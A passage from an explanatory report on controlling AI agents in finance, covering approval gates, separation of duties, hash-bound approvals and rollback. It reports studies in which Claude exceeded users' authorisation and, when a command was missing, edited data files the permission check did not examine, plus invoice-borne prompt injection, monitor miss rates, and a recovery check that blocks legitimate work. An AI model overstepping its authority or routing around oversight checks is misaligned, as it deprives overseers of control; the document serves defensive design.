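- The service checks the total and adds the new entry in a single step. If 24 requests arrive at once and it checks them all before adding any, each one sees a total of zero.
- The total returns to zero only when a person has reviewed the entries behind it.

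The last rule matters because EBITDA covers twelve months. If the total reset every quarter, the agent could post $30,000 of errors in each of four quarters, and EBITDA would be wrong by $120,000.

AWS also recommends looking at how often requests arrive, at what time of day and from where. For example, twenty-four cancellations in a minute are worth questioning even if they total only $2,400.

### Four levels of authority for one entry

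| Level | What the agent does | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Writes the entry in a chat or report, and an accountant types it in | The agent needs no right to change anything | It saves the least time, and retyping adds errors |
| Save a draft | Saves the entry with its evidence for a second person to approve | The reviewer sees exactly what will be posted | Someone has to review every entry |
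| Post below a limit | Posts small entries itself and drafts the rest | Reviewers can concentrate on large or unusual entries | Small errors stay in the books until someone looks |
| Post freely | Posts any entry its role permits | The books are always up to date | One misreading can change profit by $240,000 |

Limiting an agent to suggesting changes makes sense when it is new or reads documents from strangers, because a malicious instruction in an invoice can then reach the ledger only through an accountant. It is a poor permanent arrangement because accountants who type in the changes themselves can introduce errors the agent did not make, such as entering $24,000 instead of $240,000.

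Most of the advice from finance chiefs and vendors favors having agents save drafts. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software told CFO Upside that he would want a person to approve AI-prepared journal entries before he considered more autonomy, and that controls should be built into the accounting process, "not left to a prompt." His company sells finance software, so he has an interest in where those controls go. Irina Berkon, CFO of the blockchain company Metallicus, says that an agent able to prepare or initiate a payment request should not automatically be able to approve and execute the transaction.

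AWS's guidance is less consistent. Its page on human review suggests that even low-risk changes need one reviewer, but its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions by themselves, and medium-risk ones as long as an operator knows about them. Read literally, the first page would require approval for saving a draft, so the reviewer would approve the same accrual twice.

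The main argument for posting small recurring entries automatically is that it leaves reviewers more attention for large ones. Suppose 12 of the example company's 13 monthly entries are for $500 each and the other is the $240,000 contractors' accrual. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each entry spends an hour on the small ones and only five minutes on the accrual. Approving the small entries in advance would free that hour for the accrual. AWS also warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and the World Economic Forum expects reviewers to defer to the agent more as the volume grows.

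The risk is small in any one month, but 12 wholly wrong entries a month would total $72,000 over a year, more than enough to hide the loan breach. The entries would reach the $30,000 cumulative limit after five months, and someone would then have to review all 60 together.

AWS describes a way to give this kind of advance approval, in which a reviewer approves a specific pattern once and later operations that match it go ahead. The company should be able to audit and revoke each approval, and riskier operations should need fresh confirmation or be ineligible for it. For example, a reviewer could approve "Accrue up to $600 a month for this cleaning company until December", but "Post recurring expenses" would be too broad because it covers any supplier and any amount.

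A company may not need an agent for an entry that is identical every month. The World Economic Forum treats fully scripted work as ordinary automation, and many ledgers can repeat a fixed entry on schedule, which avoids the risk of an AI model misreading something. Automatic posting by an agent is easier to justify for small costs that vary, such as electricity, because the amount has to be read from each bill.

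Tests of AI models' accounting so far do not support letting an agent freely post entries that could change a loan ratio or a bonus. Still, the case for posting freely is stronger than its place in the table suggests. An accountant can correct any entry while September is open, so the company could let the agent post everything and review the whole month before the close. Managers would have current figures every day, but they might act on wrong ones, and the reviewer would have to find the agent's mistakes among everything else in the ledger.

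The World Economic Forum recommends expanding an agent's authority only when evidence supports it. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 1% of its small entries wrong, a company needs to see about 300 correct entries in a row, assuming that errors are independent. At 12 entries a month, that takes 25 months. Drafts that people check count toward the 300, so the company can gather the evidence before it lets the agent post anything.

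### Who may approve an agent's entry

Nick Leeson brought down the British bank Barings in 1995 with about £827 million of concealed trading losses. He ran its trading operation in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. Internal auditors had pointed out the weakness the year before. An opinion article, Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), applies the lesson to AI agents, arguing that consequential actions need a second approver and that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did. In a finance department, the audit trail should therefore come from the ledger software, not from the agent's own summary of its work, and the agent's account should not have permission to edit it.

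A company might want to use a second agent as the approver because it is fast and always available. Berkon warns that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share the same permissions or vulnerabilities. Suppose the first agent gets 10 of 100 accruals wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, would let one through. A second agent with the same model, instructions and documents may misread a contract in the same way as the first. If it misses eight of the ten errors, the company has two approvals on record and almost as many errors as before. These numbers are invented, but models do tend to fail the same accounting tasks repeatedly. A malicious instruction in an invoice could also fool both agents.

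The company can make a second agent more independent by using a different developer's model and giving it different evidence. For example, the second agent could estimate contractor costs from purchase orders without seeing the first agent's draft, and a large difference between the two figures would be a reason to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before it Needs Freedom* suggests having one model check another's output before a person sees it, so that the person can concentrate on decisions that need judgment. This is sensible as long as the person still approves the final figure.

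Whoever configures the agent should not approve its entries either. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told CFO Upside that companies should separate these two roles. Suppose the example company's controller tells the agent to accrue only costs for which it has an invoice, because she believes that is the policy. The agent leaves out the contractors. If she also reviews the accruals, they look complete to her because they follow her own rule. A dishonest controller could write the same instruction on purpose and approve the result, and the ledger would show that the agent prepared the entries and she approved them.

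The same separation should cover changes to the agent's instructions, its allowed accounts and its limits. Raising the cumulative limit from $30,000 to $300,000 doesn't post any entries, but it allows every entry in the example above. The company should record each change with its date and reason, and have someone other than the requester approve it.

Separating preparation from approval is harder in a small team. Garner Health has four accountants, so one could configure the agent and another could approve its entries, but they would have to cover for each other during vacations. If the approver is away, the company can leave the drafts waiting or ask the CFO to approve them. It should not give approval rights to the accountant who configures the agent for any period that includes the close, even a week.

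## Designing the approval step for final actions

Once a company has decided who may approve an agent's entries, it has to decide which actions are worth that person's time. An approval gate blocks an action until an authorized person or a separate check allows it. Every gate takes time, and it prevents harm only if the approver notices what is wrong.

### When to ask

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Without approval, the company expects to lose *p* × *L* each time the agent acts. If an approver catches a share *d* of the errors, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but each review costs *c*. The saving is the difference between the two losses, so approval pays when

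*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The inputs below are illustrative, except that the 13.6% comes from an experiment described in the next subsection.

| | Draft edit | Final figure, careful approver | Final figure, tired approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error (*p*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from an error (*L*) | $20 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 50% | 50% | 13.6% |
| Benefit of asking | $0.20 | $2,000 | $544 |
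| Expected loss that remains | $0.20 | $2,000 | $3,456 |

If reviewing the draft edit costs $2, the company would spend $2 to save 20 cents. The final figure is worth reviewing even with the tired approver, because a CFO who spends two hours on it at $150 an hour costs $300, which is less than the $544 the review would save.

But most of the risk remains when the approver is tired. Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% would be worth another $1,456 each time the company finalizes such a figure, so it makes sense to spend money to help the approver see errors.

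The formula leaves out several things:

- It treats *d* as fixed, although each extra request can make the approver less attentive to the next one.
- Approvers also reject correct entries, which costs time and can leave the books wrong.
- *L* is an average. A company that could not survive its bank demanding $17.4m should ask even when the average loss looks small.
- The errors an approver catches may be the cheap ones. A wrong date is easier to spot than a plausible but wrong account.
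- It covers only actions that the agent proposes, not an accrual that it never drafts.

Some approvals are required whatever result the formula gives. For example, the CEO and CFO must certify Form 10-Q even if they are sure it is right.

### How many errors approvers catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a separate AI model judges risky actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compares the two approaches.

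A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

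The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. In the formula, this drop lowers the benefit of reviewing the final figure from $680 to $200. A company that makes its CFO approve 50 draft edits first would spend $100 on those reviews, gain $10 from them and lose $480 of the benefit of reviewing the final figure.

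In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need more changes. Many users also stop the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic sells the product and ran the study to support a decision about it. The work was coding, and the testers had no stake in the test environment. An accountant reviewing her own employer's profit has more to lose and might catch much more than the testers' 13.6%. But an accrual posted to the wrong account looks ordinary, so it may be harder to catch than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. The study is good evidence that attention falls with repetition, but it does not give a catch rate for accountants.

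### Why the automated check's miss rate varies so much

By November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode, with some exceptions such as a configuration for health data, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A finance team might want a similar check on its own agent. Auto mode's miss rate ranges from 11% to 81% in the results below.

| Test | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
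|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions from employees' sessions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, all unsafe actions | 142 actions in ambiguous scenarios | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions that the check examined | 91 of those 142 | 70.3% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted, clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, and the employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

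In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the check on 128 requests whose scope was unclear. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people's jobs have similar numbers. Of the 253 actions Claude tried that would change something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and the check let 115 of those through. It also blocked almost a third of the safe actions it examined.

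The results differ mainly because the cases differ. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they stress that their result does not contradict the 17%. The August commands were easier to recognize as dangerous. By then, Anthropic had also strengthened the check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases. The check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

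The check also missed some actions because it did not examine file edits inside the user's project, which users can review through the project's version history. When a command Claude expected to use was missing, Claude often edited the underlying data file instead. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. The same thing could happen in finance if a company requires approval for the posting tool but lets the agent edit, without approval, the workbook from which the CFO prepares the bank's certificate. Any action that can change a reported total needs to go through the approval step.

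Accounting errors probably resemble the ambiguous scenarios more than the planted commands. An entry might have the right supplier but the wrong month, or use an account close to the correct one. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined from March, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite its history. Similarly, "finish the September close" does not authorize a $240,000 posting.

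The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a document can influence it. But without the documents, it often can't determine whether the agent found a value in one or made it up. It could stop an agent from emailing the bank without permission, but it could not verify that a figure of $240,000 matches the timesheets.

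Automated checks are still worth having for small actions because they are cheap. In a coding test described below, an AI approver cost about two cents per task. The $20 draft edit is too small to justify a person's time, but a check that catches only 19% of errors saves almost eight cents on it. False alarms would reduce that benefit because someone has to sort them out.

The results support adding an automated check before a person reviews a final figure. The check can return obviously faulty requests to the agent, which leaves fewer for the person to read. The results don't support replacing the person, and Anthropic itself writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

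### Three approvals for a mistaken payment

Adding reviewers does not guarantee a better review. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send only interest to the lenders behind a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them the outstanding principal, which was not due for another three years.

*Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), a federal appeals court opinion from the Second Circuit, describes how this happened. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to handle this in Citibank's software was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. But the software sent payments to outsiders unless someone suppressed that option.

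Citibank required three people to approve the transaction. One entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager gave the final approval. According to the trial court's findings, suppressing the payment meant filling in three fields on the screen. The staff filled in one, and all three believed this was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning would have looked normal.

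Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. It had meant to pay $7.8 million, according to Courthouse News. Some lenders returned a total of about $385 million, but others refused to return roughly $500 million, and in February 2021 the trial court ruled that they could keep it. The appeals court overturned that judgment on September 8, 2022, holding that the lenders' managers had notice of the mistake and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

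The ruling came 25 months after the payment. The payment was an R3 action in the classes used earlier, because recovery depended on the recipients and then on the courts. Another company might not get the same result. The Revlon loan was not due for three years and was trading at 20% to 30% of its face value, so an unannounced repayment in full should have looked strange to the recipients.

Citibank's reviewers all misunderstood the screen in the same way, so the extra reviews added nothing. A line reading "Amount leaving the bank: about $900 million" would have given them a better chance of catching the error, because they could have noticed it without understanding the three fields.

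### Showing the effect before it happens

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with AI approvers for coding agents. The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, because it may run a program whose contents the approver never sees. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated environment that it can restore, then gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the approver rejected the command.

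Researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the AI approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

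Predicting a command's effects reduced harm, but the approver still flagged harmless commands just as often. Observing the effects nearly eliminated these false alarms. An approver given the command and its observed effects, but not the conversation, did better still, with harm in 1.0% of tasks. The difference was only about seven tasks, but it gives some reason not to fill an approval screen with the agent's explanations.

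Timing also mattered. Another system showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relied on the agent to undo any harm. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the 102 still ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, and none of the approvers was a person. A ledger is also simpler than a computer program, because software can calculate exactly how an entry changes the balances. The posting service can apply a draft to a copy of the balances and show the resulting profit and loan ratio before anyone approves the draft. The copy must not be able to send emails or payments. Wu and colleagues disconnect their test environment from the network because restoring it can't recall anything that has already been sent.

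### Asking less often

In the close counted earlier, the example company's agent makes 85 draft edits and 13 postings, closes September and emails the bank. Asking before every change would produce 100 requests. The same close could need only five:

1. Before the agent starts, an accountant reviews its plan for the month's accruals, with the expected amounts.
2. Once the drafts are ready, she reviews the 12 entries of $500 as one list.
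3. She reviews the $240,000 contractors' accrual separately.
4. The controller approves closing September.
5. The CFO approves the bank's certificate.

The plan gives the accountant the best chance to catch a missing accrual, because they can compare it with something other than the agent's drafts. The plan should list every supplier with costs in July or August but none in September. The contractors would then appear even though the agent had drafted no entry for them.

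Approving the plan must not count as approving the postings, or the company would repeat the error in the automated check, which treated an earlier agreement as covering more than it did. Each item on the list of small entries also needs an upper limit. Without one, the contractors' accrual could be among the 13 entries, and one click could approve it along with the cleaning bill.

The approval screen should have no "don't ask again" button. If an accountant wants a recurring entry to go through without an approval request, she can propose a change to the agent's limits, which someone else has to approve.

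### A poor screen and a good one

Suppose the agent does draft the contractors' accrual and asks to post it. A poor screen might look like this:

> Agent requests permission: save_record (draft 118)
>
> "I have prepared the September accrual in line with company policy and verified that all totals match."
>
> [Approve] [Deny] [Approve and don't ask again]

All the information about the entry comes from the agent that prepared it. The accountant would have to open another program to see the amount, and by her fiftieth approval request she probably won't.

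A better screen would contain the following. The details of the evidence are invented.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Request | Post draft 118 to September |
| Entry | Debit contractor expense $240,000, credit liability for unbilled costs $240,000, dated September 30 |
| Reversal | Scheduled for October 1 |
| Pre-tax income for the quarter | $1,000,000 before, $760,000 after |
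| Trailing twelve-month EBITDA | $6.00m before, $5.76m after |
| Debt divided by EBITDA | 2.90 before, 3.02 after: **over the 3.0 limit** |
| Executive bonuses | Earned before, not earned after |
| Evidence | 24 timesheets and contracts, each linked to its amount |
| Not yet confirmed | No invoices received; two timesheets lack a manager's signature |
| Earlier decisions | None |
| Approval covers | This version only, until 5 p.m. on October 7 |
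| Choices | Approve this version, or return it with a reason |

The before and after figures should come from the ledger software, not from the agent. If the agent had debited prepaid expenses by mistake, income would be $1,000,000 both before and after the entry. An accountant who knows that contractors are a cost would immediately see that something was wrong, even without checking the account number.

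The line for unconfirmed items should come from fixed checks where possible, such as whether each timesheet has a signature, because an agent that has misread a document won't list the misreading as unconfirmed.

When there are only a few requests, the company can also ask the approver to do a little work on each, such as adding up three of the timesheets herself or writing down roughly what she expects contractor costs to be before the screen shows the amount. This takes a few minutes for one request but would be too much to ask for 100. The company can plant errors to measure whether it raises the catch rate, as a later section explains.

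One drawback of showing the consequences is that the approver learns who would gain from a rejection. This accrual is correct, but it costs two executives their bonuses and reveals that the company has broken its loan agreement. If one of those executives rejects it, saying "wait for the invoice", September closes with profit overstated by $240,000. The company should therefore treat a rejection that raises profit like any other change to profit. If the increase is above a set amount, someone with no bonus at stake should review the rejection.

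### Approval for one exact version

An approval should apply only to the content the approver saw. If the system records only "draft 118 approved", the agent could change the debit account to prepaid expenses five minutes later, and the posting service would still accept the draft. The draft's number, date and amount would be the same, but the loan ratio would go back to 2.90.

The posting service can prevent this with a hash, a short code that it calculates from the entire draft. Changing even one character produces a different code. The procedure has four steps:

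1. When the agent submits the draft, the service calculates a hash of the company, date, accounts, amounts, scheduled reversal and attached evidence.
2. The approver sees that version, and the service stores her decision with the hash, her name and the time.
3. Just before posting, the service calculates the hash again. If the two differ, it refuses to post.
4. After posting, the service marks the approval as used.

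The last step stops a repeated tool call from posting the accrual twice, which would reduce pre-tax income to $520,000.

A matching hash shows only that the draft has not changed, but the facts behind it may have changed. For example, if the contractors' invoice arrives on October 6 for $251,000, the estimate in the approved draft is out of date even though the hash still matches. Before posting, the service should check for new documents from the same suppliers and cancel the approval if it finds any.

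Other entries can also change figures that someone has already approved. Suppose the CFO approves the bank's certificate when EBITDA is $5.76m and the ratio is 3.02. If someone then posts an entry that raises EBITDA by $40,000, the ratio becomes 3.00, and the certificate would show a different ratio from the one the CFO approved. For a document that goes to outsiders, any change to a figure in it should cancel the approval.

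Applying the same rule to every accrual would produce too many repeat requests, because even a $500 posting changes pre-tax income. For accruals, the company could cancel an approval only if other entries made since then have moved pre-tax income by more than $30,000, or have changed whether the company meets its loan limit or pays a bonus. When the agent needs a new approval, the screen should mark what has changed since the last one and still show the full effect on the totals. An approver who sees only the latest small change could miss that ten small changes add up to a large one.

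An agent can also get a faulty entry approved by submitting it repeatedly. Suppose an approver has a 50% chance of catching a particular error each time she reviews the entry. If the agent submits the same entry three times, the chance that she approves it at least once is 87.5%. The service should refuse any version whose hash matches that of a rejected one, and show earlier rejections when the agent submits a changed version. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Similarly, a finance team could hand an entry to an accountant after the second rejection.

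### A second approver for what leaves the company

The formula can also show whether a second approver is worthwhile. In the $200,000 case, a first approver who catches half of the errors leaves an expected loss of $2,000. A second approver who catches half of the remaining errors saves another $1,000, if the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated. That saving easily covers the cost of a few hours' work on a filing, an earnings release or a bank certificate. For a $500 accrual, a second approver would save at most $2.50.

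At Citibank, the additional approvers repeated the same check. Giving each person a different task is better. For the bank's certificate, one accountant could trace the largest entries behind EBITDA to their evidence. The CFO could calculate the ratio from the ledger and the loan agreement without opening the agent's workbook. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own, because people easily assume that a colleague has already found any problems.

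Both approvals should carry the same hash. Otherwise the accountant might approve a certificate with a ratio of 3.02 and the CFO a later version with 2.90, and the system would count two approvals for a document that only one of them had seen.

### Silence and deadlines

An unanswered request should never count as approval. If it did, a figure could be finalized because the reviewer was busy or the email system was down, and an agent could get more approvals by sending requests when reviewers are unlikely to answer, such as at midnight.

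Leaving an action undone can cause harm. If nobody answers the request to approve the contractors' accrual before September closes, the accrual will be missing from September's figures, just as if the agent had never drafted it. The company therefore needs to decide in advance what happens to each action if nobody responds by the deadline.

| Action awaiting approval | If nobody answers in time |
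|---|---|
| Post a $500 accrual | It stays a draft, and the controller sees the total of all unposted drafts before closing |
| Post the $240,000 accrual | September cannot close until someone approves or rejects it |
| Close September | The month stays open to accountants but not to the agent |
| Send the bank's certificate | Nothing goes out, and the CFO asks the bank for more time |
| File Form 10-Q | Nothing goes out, and the company notifies the SEC that it will be late |

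A US company that can't file its quarterly report on time can submit Form 12b-25 to get five more calendar days. Filing late can still cause trouble with lenders and investors, but explaining a delay is easier than withdrawing a wrong profit figure.

Approval requests also have to arrive early enough for the approver to refuse them. If the agent submits the bank's certificate for approval 20 minutes before it is due, the CFO has to choose between approving it unread and missing the deadline. The company could require the agent to submit all accruals by October 7 and the certificate two working days before the bank expects it. Halfway through the available time, the system would remind the approver, and then alert a named deputy who has her own approval rights and did not prepare the entry or configure the agent.

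While the agent waits for approval, it can continue with work that does not depend on the answer. It should not look for another way to finish the task, as Claude did when it edited data files because a command was missing. An urgent request can go to the front of the approver's list, but it needs the same evidence as any other, especially if the urgency comes from an email the agent has read.

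## Preparing to correct what the agent has done

Approvers miss errors, so some wrong entries will reach the ledger even with a good approval step. The company can correct them more easily if it prepares before the agent acts. Research on AI agents offers limited help with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and run for long periods, classified 435 works and found only 27 that offer any way to roll back what an agent has done.

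### Making an action recoverable before it runs

Staging means keeping an entry outside the ledger until everything that belongs with it is ready. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents' tool calls, releases a group of staged actions only if the group fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy, none of its outside effects have left the system yet, and the system can undo any internal changes. At the example company, a group could consist of the contractors' accrual and the tax entry calculated from it. If the accrual fails a check, the tax entry stays in staging too, so the ledger needs no correction.

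Entries can go out of date while they wait. The system in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore commits a group only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. In a close, a tax entry would not post while an accountant's earlier change to September's expenses was still queued.

A delay before release gives people time to change their minds after approval. If the posting service holds approved entries until 5 p.m., an accountant who approves one at 10 a.m. has seven hours to withdraw it without making a correcting entry. The delay helps only if someone uses it, for example to review a list of everything due for release that afternoon. It also has to end before the approval expires and before September closes, or a correct accrual will miss the quarter.

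Besides earlier versions of drafts, the software should save links between records. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If two of the contractors' 24 timesheets turn out to be false, the company can follow the links to the accrual, the tax entry and the bank's certificate.

The preview that shows an entry's effect on profit can also test the correction. The posting service applies the correcting entry to the same copy of the balances and checks that each balance returns to its earlier value. If one doesn't, the company finds out before it posts anything.

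Finally, each time the agent posts an entry, it can also draft a correcting entry with the debits and credits swapped. A person who later finds a mistake can approve that draft instead of working out the entry under pressure.

### The entries that correct the missing $240,000

The agent could not have prepared a correction for the contractors' accrual, because it had not detected that the accrual was missing. If an accountant finds the omission while September is open, or after someone reopens the month, these entries correct the omission.

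| Date | Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Contractor expense | $240,000 | |
| | Liability for unbilled costs | | $240,000 |
| September 30 | Income tax payable | $50,400 | |
| | Income tax expense | | $50,400 |
| October 1 | Liability for unbilled costs | $240,000 | |
| | Contractor expense | | $240,000 |

The first entry records the cost. The second lowers the quarter's tax from $210,000 to $159,600, which is necessary only if the company has already recorded tax on the higher profit. The third is the routine reversal on the first day of the next period.

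The correcting entry is different if the agent posted the accrual but debited prepaid expenses. The liability is then correct, so the entry debits contractor expense and credits prepaid expenses. The original accrual's reversal is still scheduled for October 1, though, and will credit prepaid expenses a second time. The accountant has to replace it with the reversal in the table. Otherwise prepaid expenses will show a negative balance of $240,000, and October's expenses will include a cost already recorded in September.

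### Undoing several steps in order

An agent often makes several changes that depend on each other, and one of the later ones may fail. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this problem in databases, where a long transaction can tie up data that shorter ones need. It proposes splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions make up for those that completed.

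*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of AI agents. Each step *T* has a compensating step *C*, so if the third step fails, the system runs *C*2 and then *C*1. In the following close, the agent has debited the wrong account, and the software won't close September because no contract supports the prepaid balance.

| Step | What happens | Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
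| *T*1 | Post the accrual | Prepaid expenses | Liability for unbilled costs | $240,000 |
| *T*2 | Post the quarter's tax | Income tax expense | Income tax payable | $210,000 |
| *T*3 | Close September | Fails | | |
| *C*2 | Reverse the tax | Income tax payable | Income tax expense | $210,000 |
| *C*1 | Reverse the accrual and cancel its scheduled reversal | Liability for unbilled costs | Prepaid expenses | $240,000 |

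The agent can then start again with the right account, post tax of $159,600 and close the month.

Ledger entries are additive, so reversing the accrual first would produce the same final balances. The order matters when one step blocks another. If September had closed before a later step failed, someone would have to reopen it before anyone could post *C*2 or *C*1. The order also matters if the recovery stops halfway. After *C*2 alone, the books show a quarter with no income tax, so nobody should run reports until *C*1 is finished. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, require a compensation to run to completion once it has begun. The posting service can meet this requirement by recording each finished step and resuming after the last recorded one if it crashes.

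Compensation is the wrong response to some failures. If the September books fail to close because the software is down, the agent should wait and try again. Reversing a correct accrual instead would raise profit by $240,000 and hide the loan breach.

Chang and Geng's system records each operation's inputs and outputs, the action that would compensate for it, and the operations that depend on it. It uses these dependencies to choose which steps to undo. The 12 accruals of $500 do not depend on the contractors' accrual, so they can stay. Chang and Geng tested the system on planning problems such as a Thanksgiving dinner and travel to a wedding, which provide little evidence of how well it would choose which steps to undo in a real ledger.

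Some steps have no compensating action *C*. For example, nothing fully compensates for sending the bank a wrong certificate, so the certificate should be sent only after every step that could still fail.

### Deriving a recovery before the call

A system could also refuse any call that it finds no way to undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with a check that runs before each call that would change something. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone, using five types of relation. The check combines these relations with the current state of the records and works backward from the proposed call to assemble a sequence of recovery steps. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. In the table, *w* is the person's confidence in the relation, and the accounting examples are invented.

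| How the effect can be undone | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An opposite action exists | *w* | Restore the old version of a draft |
| Undoing works within a limit | *w* if the limit holds now, otherwise 0 | Withdraw an entry before its 5 p.m. release |
| A further action compensates | *w* × (1 − share lost) | Correct a posted accrual |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 | Permanently close September |
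| The effect reaches outsiders | 0 | Email the bank |

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the check blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the person is 95% confident that a correcting entry works and deducts 10% for the extra work involved. Posting an accrual of any amount then scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the agent may go ahead. If the person deducts 20% instead, the score falls to 0.76 and the check blocks the posting.

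Kang and colleagues tested the check with six AI models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each field and compared each model's average task scores with and without the check. Scores rose with the check in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field.

| Field | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
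|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

In the airline test, the four weaker models improved and the two strongest got worse. In retail, the check often blocked returns and exchanges because they affect outsiders, although a customer may legitimately ask for either. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the losses.

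It is also unclear whether deriving the recovery sequence helped. In one variant, Kang and colleagues kept only the first type of relation. The airline's list had none of that type, so the check refused almost every change. One model's average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full check in a separate run. The gain could therefore come from refusing calls in general. Kang and colleagues never carried out the recovery sequences or established which blocked calls would have caused harm.

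These results do not support letting such a check block a finance agent's work. Closing the month and sending the certificate are necessary even though they are hard to undo. The derived sequence would be more useful as a line on the approval screen, such as "Correcting entry: draft 119, can be posted until September closes on October 10". If the system finds no way to recover, the approver should know that before deciding.

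### When colleagues have worked since

Restoring a saved copy can also erase changes made after the edit being undone. Waghmare and Sufi edited text files and then tried three ways to undo the edit, in some cases after a second writer had changed the file. For each combination, they tested four versions of the file and got the same result with all four.

| Later change by the second writer | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Merge the versions |
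|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| To another paragraph | Later work erased | Left for a person | First edit removed, later work kept |
| To the same line | Later work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases that had any. The other two methods never did.

The same problem appeared in Git, which keeps versions of computer code. After a colleague saved a newer version, the command to go back one version removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. In a small database, deleting the table the agent created also deleted a row someone else had added. The database then matched its original state, so comparing it with the backup would not have revealed the loss.

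A conditional update worked better. It restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there, which left later changes to other rows alone. If someone had changed the same row, it did nothing. The tests were all small and artificial, with two versions of each case. They show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often. The changes came one after another, so the tests don't cover two people changing a record at the same moment.

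Loading a backup of a ledger is like restoring a whole file. If the agent posts a wrong accrual on October 3 and the company loads that morning's backup on October 6, it loses three days of everyone's entries. A correcting entry corrects only the agent's mistake.

Even a correcting entry can go wrong if a colleague has already fixed the error. Suppose the agent posts $24,000 for the contractors instead of $240,000, and saves a correction for the missing $216,000. Before that correction is posted, an accountant notices the error and posts $216,000 herself. If the agent's correction then goes through, the accruals total $456,000, and pre-tax income falls to $544,000 instead of $760,000. The posting service can prevent this by posting the correction only if the contractors' accruals still total $24,000. If the total has changed, a person should review the correction. The check and the posting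 have to happen in one step, or the accountant's entry could arrive between them.

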